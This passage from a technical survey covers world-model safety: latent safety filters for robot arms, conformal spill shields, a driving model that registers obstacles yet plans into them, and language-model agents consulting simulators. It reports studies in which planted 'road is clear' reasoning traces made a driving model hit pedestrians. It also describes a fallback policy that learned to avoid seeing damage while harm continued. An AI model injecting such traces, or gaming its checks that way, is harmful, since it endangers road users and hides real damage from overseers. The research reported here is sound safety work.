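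Suppose a robot trained only on dry floors steps onto a wet one. Its rollout begins in an unusual state, but after a few steps the predicted states resemble walking on a dry floor. The predictors agree and the expected cost is low, even though the real robot would be sliding.

Part of the measured fall in disagreement was to be expected, because states chosen for extreme disagreement tend to be followed by less extreme ones. Rollouts from the familiar starts avoid this problem, and their errors also grew without a rise in disagreement. The evidence for the attractor itself is weaker, because it comes from two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations, not definitive findings. They did not test hazards or predicted costs, and their rollouts were more than three times as long as SafeDreamer's.

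If predicted costs are biased in the same way, sampling more rollouts will not help. Suppose the true chance of a violation is 20% but the world model predicts 0.5%. A shield with 512 rollouts would find two or three violations on average and allow the action about 95% of the time. New observations do help. When Berger and colleagues updated the latent state with a real image before each prediction, the errors stayed small if the starting state was familiar and shrank if it was unfamiliar. An agent that replans at every step can therefore correct its course if the danger becomes visible in time to avoid it.

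## Robots that cannot see heat or a full bottle

A fresh image can correct a drifting rollout only if it shows the danger. An ordinary colour camera barely shows how hot a pan of wax is and doesn't show whether an opaque bottle is full. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, built safety controllers for robot arms in both situations. With colour images alone, the controller for the wax failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. It took control of the arm, often early, but then left the pan on the heat.

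### How a latent safety filter decides

The controller is a latent safety filter, a design that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). An ordinary task policy controls the robot until the policy's next action would lead to a state whose predicted safety is too low. A fallback policy then takes over, as with the shields added to DreamerV3.

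A classifier gives each latent state $z$ a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state counts as a failure. From these margins the filter learns a value $V$, defined by the recursion

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the next state that the world model predicts for action $a$, and $\gamma$ is a discount just below 1. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1 and the predictions certain, $V$ would be the lowest margin on the safest path from $z$. The minimum stops later safety from making up for an earlier failure, and the maximum assumes that the robot will take the best action available.

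Suppose a warm pan has a margin of 0.1, but its wax will go on heating for one more step whatever the robot does, which takes the margin to −0.1. The warm pan's value is the smaller of the two, −0.1. The wax has not overheated yet, but nothing can now prevent it. A cooler pan has a margin of 0.3. Holding it still leads to the warm pan, while lifting it leads to a state with a value of 0.2, so the cooler pan's value is

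$$\min\{0.3,\; \max(-0.1,\; 0.2)\} = 0.2$$

If the task policy proposes holding the cooler pan still, the filter computes a value of −0.1 for the next state and hands control to the fallback policy, which lifts the pan. In the wax experiment, the filter switched to the fallback policy at any value of 0.3 or less, to allow for errors in $V$.

The value and the fallback policy are both trained on rollouts of up to 16 steps. During operation, the filter predicts only one step ahead, to check the task policy's next action.

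### Avoiding the sight of damage

Kim and colleagues also built a simulated version of the problem, in which a vehicle starts at rest on a circular hot plate, still cool enough to drive off in time. In infrared images, the vehicle gets brighter as it heats up. In colour images, it looks the same however hot it gets, and a burn becomes visible only after the vehicle has left the plate. A fallback policy trained with both kinds of image drove the vehicle off the plate, while one trained with colour images alone left it there.

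The recursion explains this behaviour. On the plate, a hot vehicle looks the same as a cool one in the colour images, so staying appears to keep the margin positive. Leaving can reveal a burnt vehicle, which has a negative margin. The maximum therefore favours staying, and the policy learns to avoid images of damage even though the vehicle is being damaged on the plate.

In the wax task, a Franka robot arm held a pan over a hot plate. The task policy kept it there, so the wax would overheat unless the filter intervened. The limit was 72°C (77°C in the paper's first version), and an infrared camera supplied the labels. Kim and colleagues trained three Dreamer world models on recordings of human operators moving the pan up and down. They then trained a filter in each model and ran each filter 20 times.

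| Images the model received | Images it learned to reconstruct | Trials in which the filter lifted the pan | Safe states classified as overheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 13.1% |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.1% |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 100% | 7.7% |

The last column comes from a separate test on recordings and gives false alarms as a share of all states, about 10% of which were overheated. All three models recognised nearly every overheated state after seeing five frames. The colour-only model's main fault was that more than half of its alarms were false.

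The colour-only model's false alarms hid actions that would have prevented overheating. In one example, the model correctly predicted that the pan would rise but wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat. If lifting appears as dangerous as staying, training does not teach the fallback policy to lift. The filter could therefore detect danger and take control without having learned which action would help.

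The 95% confidence interval for the colour-only filter's success rate runs from 4% to 39%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Stopping training at a bad point is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers used the best saved version of each policy. But a trial ended when the robot lifted the pan or when the predicted margin fell below zero, so the 85% counts failures to lift the pan, not measured temperatures.

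### Measuring what an image reveals

A filter can fail because of an estimation gap, when its latent state doesn't show whether the situation is dangerous now, or because of a prediction gap, when its rollouts don't show that an action will cause harm later. Kim and colleagues propose a test for each.

The test for an estimation gap uses mutual information, which measures how much an image $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

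$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty, or entropy, before seeing the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives a score from 0, for an image that reveals nothing, to 1, for an image that settles the question. Since the remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate directly, the researchers trained a linear probe on the world model's image encodings and used

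$$I(Y;X) \ge H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln Q(Y \mid X)\big]$$

where $Q(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. For the wax, colour images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801.

The gap in ordinary accuracy is much smaller, with 0.870 for colour and 0.969 for infrared. The colour figure is high only because most images are safe. If 10% of the images show overheated wax, a probe that labels every image safe has an accuracy of 0.90 but provides no information. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and overheated images, was only 0.626 for colour, compared with 0.5 for chance. Together, the two colour figures imply that the probe detected between 25% and 38% of the overheated images, assuming that these were the minority.

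The same problem affects another of the paper's measures. The colour-only model's latent states have an F1 score of 0.92 with safe states as the positive class, but the same counts give 0.61 when overheated states are the positive class.

Mutual information is a better warning than accuracy, but a low score has several possible causes. The image may lack the information, the encoder may have dropped it, or a linear probe may be too simple to extract it. Infrared had an advantage because the labels came from infrared images. The wax scores are based on only four test recordings.

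The test for a prediction gap runs the world model forward through recorded actions and compares its forecasts with what happened. Over 16 steps, the models with and without infrared input both missed about a fifth of the overheated states, but false alarms fell from 14.8% of all states for the colour-only model to 0.4% for the model with infrared. The infrared input helped the model recognise safe futures, which the fallback policy relies on to find an escape.

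### Spills that the model considered unlikely

In the rice task, the robot handled an opaque bottle, and some movements would spill its contents. The task policy proposed actions in chunks of 16. For each chunk, the world model predicted eight future frames, and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill in each. If the highest probability was below a threshold, the robot carried out the first half of the chunk and planned again. Otherwise, it held still.

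The threshold matters because the model can give a low spill probability to a chunk that then causes a spill. Kim and colleagues set it by conformal calibration, which uses the probabilities the model predicted before recorded spills. They allowed the shield to accept at most 12% of the chunks that cause a spill. With 50 recorded spills, the method sorts the predicted probabilities from lowest to highest and uses the sixth as the threshold. The shield would then have accepted five of the 50 chunks, or 10%.

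With colour images alone, the robot had to stop whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%, because the model had rated some of the recorded spills no more likely than that. With a second model that also received readings from a touch sensor, which help to reveal whether the bottle is full, the robot had to stop only when the predicted chance reached 24%. Both shields have the same limit on missed spills, but to meet it the colour-only shield has to stop the robot at much weaker signs of danger.

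The 12% is an average over calibration sets and future spills, and it holds only if future spills resemble the recorded ones. It also applies to each dangerous chunk separately, so a robot that repeatedly proposes dangerous chunks will eventually get one past the shield. Calibration only adjusts the point at which the robot stops. The robot then holds still, which prevents a spill but would overheat the wax in the wax task.

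### Learning about heat without an infrared camera

The wax problem was remedied by using infrared images only in training. The third model in the table received colour images but had to reconstruct both kinds, so its latent state had to include an estimate of the heat. A single colour image still contained no more information about the heat than before, and the mutual-information score was 0.15. But the latent state also has a memory, so it can combine a series of images and actions with what the model has learned about how wax heats up. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

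This is good evidence that the colour-only filter failed because of its world model, since the sensors, the task and the filter's training method were the same. It also shows that a low mutual-information score for single images doesn't mean that a controller with memory must fail.

The remedy also made the filter more cautious than necessary. With an infrared camera, the filter consistently intervened just before the limit, but without one it intervened earlier and at more varied temperatures. The model had learned that lifting makes the wax safer, but it still couldn't determine the wax's exact temperature.

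### Planning for what the sensors miss

Some unseen factors can't be estimated even from a series of images. In an example from Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may deliver the egg intact or flip it, depending on its mass and the oil on the spatula. A world model trained on such data predicts a range of outcomes, and the robot can prepare for the worst plausible one:

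$$\min_a \; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f(z,a)}\big[J(z')\big]$$

Here $J$ is the cost of a predicted state, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains plausible versions of the world model's prediction. $\mathcal{F}$ has to be restricted because an unrestricted search for bad outcomes would find disasters that could never happen and rule out every action. Seo and Bajcsy limit how far a prediction may depart from the original, calibrate that limit on recorded data, and exclude states unlike those in training.

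The paper illustrates the method with a simulated car whose steering sometimes works in reverse. Turning right appears to take the car safely past an obstacle, but would send it into the obstacle if the steering were reversed. Driving straight is safe either way. On a real Franka arm, the method reduced a safety filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%. It can only prepare for dangers that the world model predicts as possible, so it would offer little protection against one that the training data never revealed.

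*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that becomes more cautious as predicted latent states diverge from those computed from new observations. This suits a world model that makes visible mistakes, but the filter would probably give no warning about heat that the camera doesn't show, because the heat would be missing from both states.

### Lost by the sensor or lost by the encoder

The wax experiment mainly concerns sensing. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports a similar problem with obstacles. When an arm and an obstacle overlap in a camera image without depth information, the filter has trouble telling whether they are touching or one is behind the other.

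A world model can also lose information about a danger that the sensors recorded, because its encoder compresses the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and point out that a detail with no bearing on reward may still matter for safety. They sort evidence into four grades by how directly it concerns the world model. Tests of the world model itself come first, followed by tests of a neighbouring part such as a controller, tests of a whole system that don't isolate the world model, and background material. They separately record whether a result concerns predictions, plans, executed behaviour or long-term operation.

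Wang and colleagues say that few studies directly examine compression loss and safety. The studies they cite on compression tested world models and found that visual distractions could take up a model's capacity and reduce task performance, but none established that a model had discarded a physical hazard.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, come closer to measuring this loss. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and count the safe and unsafe transitions in each. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject an unsafe transition only by rejecting every safe one in the same cell. The smallest share of safe transitions that it must refuse, if it is to accept no recorded unsafe one, is the overlap

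$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

where cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe transitions. Suppose three cells contain 60, 30 and 10 safe transitions, and only the last two also contain unsafe ones. The filter must refuse both of those cells, so it loses 40% of the safe transitions.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to train a safety filter in a simulated task where a ball had to get past a block that was visible only in the camera image. The first trained a classifier on the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second also used safety labels to train the world model. The third trained a separate encoder on the safety labels and left the world model unchanged. This encoder had the lowest overlap, and at the same permitted rate of missed dangers, its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

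All three designs had access to the same observations, so the sensors can't account for the difference. The result suggests that the world model's encoder had lost safety information, or at least made it harder to use. Overlap can't show which, because it depends on the size of the cells. If each cell were small enough to hold only one transition, every encoder would have zero overlap. A separate encoder can recover what the world model's encoder dropped, but Mootz and colleagues also prove that no encoder can distinguish two situations that produce identical observations.

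## A driving model that registers an obstacle and does not stop in time

The filter for the wax pan failed because colour images do not show heat. Cercola and colleagues studied a visible hazard, a stationary obstacle in the lane ahead of a car. They tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. It generates a trajectory directly and does not search over rollouts, so it is not a planner with a world model in the sense used so far. This section includes it because they measured availability, authority and capacity to respond on one hazard in one model. They could read the obstacle's presence from the model's internal representation, yet more than half of the planned trajectories ran into it. The model braked in time when they added the obstacle's position to the process that generates the trajectory.

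### From camera images to a trajectory

Alpamayo-1.5 is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces actions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model's data sheet, lists a language model with 8.2 billion parameters and an "action expert" with 2.3 billion. Alpamayo-1.5 takes in camera video, text and the ego history, a record of the car's recent positions and headings, which indicates its speed.

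According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the language model first writes a short reasoning trace that links a driving decision to its causes. The action expert then turns random noise into a trajectory, and each of its layers uses the language model's stored internal states. An obstacle can therefore affect the plan through the images or through the trace.

The action expert uses a method called flow matching. In training, it receives mixtures of a recorded trajectory $a$ and random noise $\epsilon$,

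$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a$$

and learns to predict the direction from noise to trajectory, $a - \epsilon$. To make a new plan, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction $v$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t \; v(x_k, t_k; c)$$

Here $x_k$ is the half-finished trajectory and $c$ is everything the language model supplies. The finished plan covers 6.4 seconds. Because the noise is random, the same scene can produce different plans, and Cercola and colleagues usually drew six plans per scene.

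### The same road with and without the obstacle

The researchers built matched scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Matched scenes had the same location, car motion and four camera views, and differed only in whether an obstacle was present. The researchers first used 144 scenes with an obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead and 24 empty scenes at six sites. They then used 91 scenes with an obstacle and 12 empty scenes at six new sites with a different layout and appearance.

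To test availability, they trained a linear probe on the model's visual representation to tell the two kinds of scene apart. It reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.998. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen obstacle scene higher than a randomly chosen empty one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 144 obstacle scenes and 24 empty ones, 0.998 would mean that the probe ranked about 7 of the 3,456 pairs wrongly. Since the scenes differed only in the obstacle, the probe could not have succeeded by using another feature of the road.

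The plans did much worse than the probe. The planned path of the car's body overlapped the ground under the obstacle in 58.1% of samples at the first six sites and 65.0% at the new ones. Such overlaps occurred in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away. The model did respond to these obstacles. At 8 metres, most of its plans braked the car nearly to a stop, but too late to stay clear.

The car might correct a bad plan a moment later, so Cercola and colleagues let the model replan repeatedly in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real drives. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes, front collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five. At the relevant moments, the car could still have stopped by braking at no more than 1.4 m/s², which reduces its speed by about 5 km/h each second.

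A second test used a car that was already driving ahead instead of adding one. The car either continued or stopped at a place it had actually passed through. In 24 of the 38 scenes, the model's car had to brake to avoid the stopped car. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the run in which the other car drove on, but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. The stopped car therefore influenced the model's driving, but often not enough to prevent a collision.

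### What sets the planned distance

The researchers took 120 recorded drives, removed one input at a time, and measured how much the plan changed. Removing the ego history changed the distance the car planned to cover about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Removing only the record of turning, while keeping the speed, had less effect than blanking the cameras, so speed must account for most of the difference. The cameras had much more relative influence on steering. In another 120 drives that NVIDIA had marked as unusual, including ones with roadworks and crowds of pedestrians, removing the ego history changed the planned distance about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras.

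Even an excellent driving model would probably show a large ratio on open roads, so the ratio alone does not prove a fault. A car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds at 10 m/s but 32 metres at 5 m/s, so a planner without the car's speed as an input can be wrong by tens of metres on any road. The cameras affect the distance mainly when there is a reason to slow down. The matched scenes and the stopped car are better evidence, because the correct plan in those tests depends on the obstacle.

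### When the reasoning calls for a stop

The reasoning trace did little to make up for the weak effect of the images. When Cercola and colleagues swapped traces between the 120 drives, the planned distance changed less than it did under any other change they tried. They also turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance grew slightly, by 0.41 metres.

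The second result is weaker than it looks. Plans at 8 metres already bring the car almost to a stop, so there is little distance left to remove. Turning the obstacle vehicle sideways also adds room. If the vehicle is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide and turns around its centre, its nearest side moves about 1.35 metres away, so a good driver could go slightly farther. Cercola and colleagues treat the test as supporting evidence only, because the images changed along with the trace.

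Other researchers have edited the trace while keeping the images fixed. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote Alpamayo-1.5's stated decisions in 349 real driving events. The most effective kind of edit moved the trajectory 19.46% as far as blanking the cameras did. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined only one scene this way in *CausalDriveBench*, and contradictory traces did not change the model's trajectory.

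In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the same model. On an empty road in CARLA, a planted trace about a car ahead shortened the distance planned for the next 2 seconds by an average of 0.39 metres. When they planted it at every step, the car was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. A shift of 0.4 metres in one plan can therefore add up to a large difference over repeated planning.

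They also planted "road is clear" traces in front of real obstacles in the simulator. The car then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, though it had stopped every time without the planted trace. When a stationary car blocked the lane, the model stopped despite the false trace. The trace seems to affect the model's driving more when the obstacle is hard to see, which makes a mistaken trace most dangerous in those cases.

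### Adding the obstacle to the trajectory generator

The remaining question is whether the action expert can produce a safe stop at all. Cercola and colleagues tested this by adding a guidance term to each step of trajectory generation:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t \; v(x_k, t_k; c) - \eta_k \nabla E(x_k)$$

The energy $E$ is a penalty for driving too far, and its gradient $\nabla E$ shows how to change the trajectory to reduce it. The strength of this adjustment, $\eta_k$, starts at zero, peaks halfway through generation and returns to zero. The network's weights stay the same.

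In simplified form, the main part of the penalty is

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} w_\tau \max(0,\; r_\tau - d_{\text{safe}})^2, \qquad d_{\text{safe}} = d - \ell - L - b$$

where $r_\tau$ is the distance covered by point $\tau$ of the plan, and the weights $w_\tau$ emphasise later points. The safe distance starts from $d$, the distance to the obstacle's centre, and subtracts half the obstacle's length $\ell$, the length $L$ of the car ahead of its rear axle, and a buffer $b$. Smaller terms discourage reversing, excessive speed and jerky motion.

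Suppose an obstacle 4 metres long has its centre 20 metres ahead, $L$ is 4 metres and the buffer is 1 metre. The safe distance is then 13 metres. A plan that reaches 18 metres exceeds it by 5 metres, so the guidance pushes its last points back. This term does not change a plan that ends at 12 metres.

With the exact position and size of the obstacle, intrusion fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first six sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. At the first six sites, all the remaining intrusions involved obstacles 8 metres away, where a car or truck left too little room to stop, so about a quarter of the original 58.1% was probably unavoidable. In the 24 must-brake scenes in AlpaSim, collisions fell from 13 to none.

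The test is good evidence that the model has the capacity to stop, even though guidance helped produce the braking. The guidance fades out before generation ends, so the last steps come almost entirely from the action expert, which could have lengthened the plan again. The action expert's own plans at 8 metres also show that it can brake hard. The test doesn't show much about whether the model drives sensibly, because the guidance was applied every time and the typical car in the must-brake scenes kept 18 metres away from the obstacle.

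The guidance also made the planned distance in real scenes track the distance to the obstacle instead of the car's speed. This was to some extent inevitable, because the researchers had included the distance to the obstacle in the penalty.

### Guidance from the model's own representation

Exact measurements of an obstacle are available in a simulator but not on a road. The researchers therefore trained small readouts to estimate, from the model's visual representation, whether an obstacle was present and how far away it was, and used these estimates to control the guidance.

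| Source of the obstacle's position | Intrusion, first six sites | Intrusion, new sites |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact measurements | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Readout of averages and similar statistics, wide camera | 13.4% | 28.6% |
| The same with a telephoto camera added | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Readout that keeps the image layout, wide camera | 16.3% | 11.7% |

The first readout appears to beat exact measurements at the original sites partly because it also braked on empty roads, where it shortened plans by 4.63 metres. At the new sites, its main weakness was overestimating the distance to nearby obstacles, because it reduced the whole image to a few statistics and lost the positions of objects. The readout that kept the layout corrected most of this error and did not shorten plans on the 12 empty roads.

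This result is better evidence than the AUC that the safety-relevant information was available. Braking in time requires knowing how far away the obstacle is as well as that it is there, and the frozen model's representation contained enough information about both to prevent most of the intrusions.

The readouts worked only in the simulator they were trained in. In AlpaSim, whose images look different, the presence readout could no longer separate runs with a hazard from runs without one. Retraining it on AlpaSim images helped, but it still distinguished a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. A moving car ahead usually doesn't require emergency braking, so for the AlpaSim collisions, the evidence that the model represents the vehicle ahead as stopped is incomplete. The drop from 13 collisions to none relied on exact measurements, and no test has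 shown the self-guided version preventing collisions in AlpaSim.

The reasoning trace added little to the decision about when to brake. Adding it to an early visual detector raised the share of hazards detected from 71% to 87%, but adding it to the better presence readout raised detection by only 0.9 percentage points and false alarms by 16.7 percentage points.

### Simulated hazards and real roads

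Every hazard in these tests was simulated. Cercola and colleagues also looked at 273 moments from real drives in which the car was moving and a stationary object lay 8 to 45 metres ahead. Only 2.50% of plans in those cases entered the object's footprint. This does not contradict the simulator results, because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and none required braking. But the simulator results can't be used to estimate how often Alpamayo-1.5 would hit something on a real road.

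The same real scenes are weaker evidence about authority than the researchers suggest. The planned distance correlated at 0.645 with the car's speed and at 0.009 with the distance to the object. A careful human driver passing parked cars might show a similar pattern, since nothing in those scenes required slowing down.

Cercola and colleagues report that all six plans entered the footprint in 21.5% of the real scenes. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 2.50%, which should then be at least 21.5%. The two figures probably come from different camera inputs. The 21.5% figure supports their argument that guidance does more than pick the best of the existing plans, so that argument depends on which inputs they used.

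Nguyen and colleagues' results conflict more directly with those of Cercola and colleagues, because Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped for a car blocking its lane in their CARLA tests. Their car approached from 60 metres away and could slow down over many successive plans, whereas Cercola and colleagues' CARLA test scored a single plan that began close to the obstacle. This difference may explain why the CARLA results disagree, but it does not explain the collisions in AlpaSim, where the model also replanned, starting from 40 metres away. Alpamayo-1.5 may also be unusually hesitant in CARLA, whose graphics differ from its training data. On an empty suburban road there, it wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it did not finish the route in any of the four trials.

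Manalu and colleagues came closer to a test on real images by erasing objects from them. After an object was erased, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning no longer mentioned it, but the trajectory did not always follow the new reasoning. In one example, the stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed about the same. Erasing an object tests whether the model stops reacting to a hazard. Adding a hazard and checking whether the model brakes is harder to do with recorded images.

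### Driving benchmarks that a planner can pass without cameras

Researchers had noticed three years earlier that driving planners rely on the car's own motion. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, on which planners score well by matching what the human driver did next. The researchers trained a small network without cameras, using 21 numbers that described the car's recent path, speed and acceleration and whether it was about to turn. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading planner with cameras. Its collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases in 4,819.

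The recorded path may have given that network an unfair advantage, because it came from the human driver whose next moves the network had to predict. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the recorded path and retrained the network, which they called Ego-MLP. They also measured how often each planned path crossed the edge of the road.

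| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD told half its real speed | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

With blank images, VAD's collisions rose by almost two thirds and its road-edge crossings by half, so it used its cameras in some of the situations that matter most. Li and colleagues describe the effect of blank images as minor, which is fair for the average error, but the average doesn't reflect these increases because the car was driving straight in 73.9% of the data.

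Newer models show a similar gap between matching a recording and avoiding a crash. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all images from the input to a driving model called Impromptu-VLA. Its error on recorded drives rose by only 7.1%, while its safety score in an interactive simulator fell by 14.6%. Even with images, the model collided in 76.6% of the simulated scenarios.

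Recorded driving can teach this reliance because people brake early. By the time a human driver is 8 metres from a stopped car, the driver has usually started braking, and a network can predict the rest of the stop by continuing the trend in the recorded speeds. Frames in which the car is still moving fast towards something stationary would teach the network to brake for the obstacle itself, but they are rare. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful in the Boston and Singapore recordings.

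In a related fault called the copycat problem, a model trained to imitate drivers learns to continue its own past motion. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a training method meant to prevent this. The resulting camera-only model scores higher than Alpamayo-1.5 in AlpaSim with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many. Some newer planners also depend less on the speed input. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), leaving out the car's own state lowered a driving score of 86.8 by only 0.6 points. NVIDIA's larger successor model, described in *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), still uses the speed input.

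Removing the speed input may not be enough to prevent these collisions. Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, a driving model that receives only video, and it collided in the same AlpaSim scenes and at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5. When they repeated a single frame so that the car seemed to be standing still, VaVAM's plans became too short to reach the obstacle. It had apparently learned to infer its speed from the video and maintain it.

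## Language-model agents that can call a world model, including in StarCraft II

In a language-model agent, a language model reads a description of the situation and writes the next action. Some of these agents can send a proposed action to a separate world model and read its prediction before they act. This exchange leaves a written record of the prediction and the action that followed, so no probe is needed to find the prediction, as one was to find the obstacle inside Alpamayo-1.5. In the strategy game StarCraft II, one agent revised about a third of its decisions after reading a prediction, but it revised about as many when it reconsidered them without one, so a revision that follows a prediction in the record may not have been caused by it.

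### How an agent consults a world model

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use a world model when an agent decides what to do. As a simulator, the model predicts the results of candidate actions so that the agent can choose among them. As a verifier, it screens or rewrites an action the agent has already proposed.

If the world model is an optional tool, the agent chooses both an action and where to try it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, write this as

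$$(c_t, a_t) = A(T_t), \qquad c_t \in \{E, W\}$$

where $A$ is the agent, $T_t$ is the record of everything so far, $E$ is the real environment and $W$ is the world model. When the agent chooses $W$, the real situation stays the same, the record gains a predicted outcome, and the agent chooses again.

Some agents make predictions within their own reasoning, so there is no separate world-model call to log. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that learned to predict how its environment responds and then made such predictions as it reasoned. In one example, it correctly predicted that changing a mail server's routing would fail because the server rejects unknown recipients before routing their mail, so it changed the recipient settings instead.

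### Agents that could simulate but often did not

Qian and colleagues tested nine models on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating to a place in realistic rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment rather than a learned world model, so wrong predictions cannot explain the results.

| Model | Attempts with a simulation | Success without access | Success with access | Frozen lake, without | Frozen lake, with |
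|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 77% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 61% | 45% |

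Six of the nine models did worse overall when they had access to the simulator. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every attempt and had the largest drop, 8 percentage points. Requiring simulation lowered average success further.

The frozen lake game has the clearest hazard. GPT-5 gained 12 percentage points there, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 16. The reported usage rates imply only 64 attempts per model, so these are changes of about 8 and 10 attempts, and either could be due to chance.

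Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predictions, based on a classification made with the help of GPT-4o. Some agents misread the outcome, some kept replanning without making progress, and others discounted the prediction and became more confident in a mistaken first guess. Attempts with more simulations succeeded less often, perhaps partly because agents simulate more when a problem is hard.

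The researchers also tested questions about images, with a video generator as the world model. GPT-5 never used the generator, and only the two Llama models used it for more than a tenth of the questions. Average accuracy barely changed for any model.

### Newer models and tomorrow's fuel

The newest model in that study was GPT-5, and the researchers left out Claude and Gemini because of cost. *DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent managed a user's day of driving in a simulated city and had to bring the car home with enough fuel or charge for the next day's commute.

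The task included the length of that commute, yet running short of energy was the most common failure for six of the eight agents. A one-sentence reminder cut these failures by 40% to 68%. The agents therefore had the information and could often act on it, but without the reminder it influenced their plans too little.

Hu and colleagues then required the agents to preview their plans in a forecast copy of the city. The average score, out of 100, rose from 34.6 to 48.2, and all eight agents improved. Claude Opus 5.5 left 2 of 144 days unfinished, down from 10, but the share of appointments it reached on time fell from 94.6% to 76.8%. Compulsory simulation did harm in the earlier study, but the two studies used different models, tasks and forms of preview. Because the agents had to use the preview, the result doesn't show how often newer models would choose to simulate.

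In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), predictions from a world model that uses a memory of past outcomes raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate in two comparisons and lowered it in two, with all four differences within the margin of error. With Gemma 4, clearing the memory at regular intervals reduced the share of exactly correct predictions in a text-based science game from 51.6% to 20.7%, but reduced the agent's success rate by only about 1 point. The tests of prediction accuracy and success rate cleared the memory on different schedules, so the comparison is rough. Still, a wrong prediction does no harm if the agent would have acted the same way anyway or can recover afterwards.

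### StarWM's loop

In StarCraft II, each player gathers minerals and gas, constructs buildings, trains units and tries to destroy the opponent. Every unit uses some of a limited supply, and a player who runs out cannot train more units until a new supply depot is ready. Players see only the areas near their own units and buildings.

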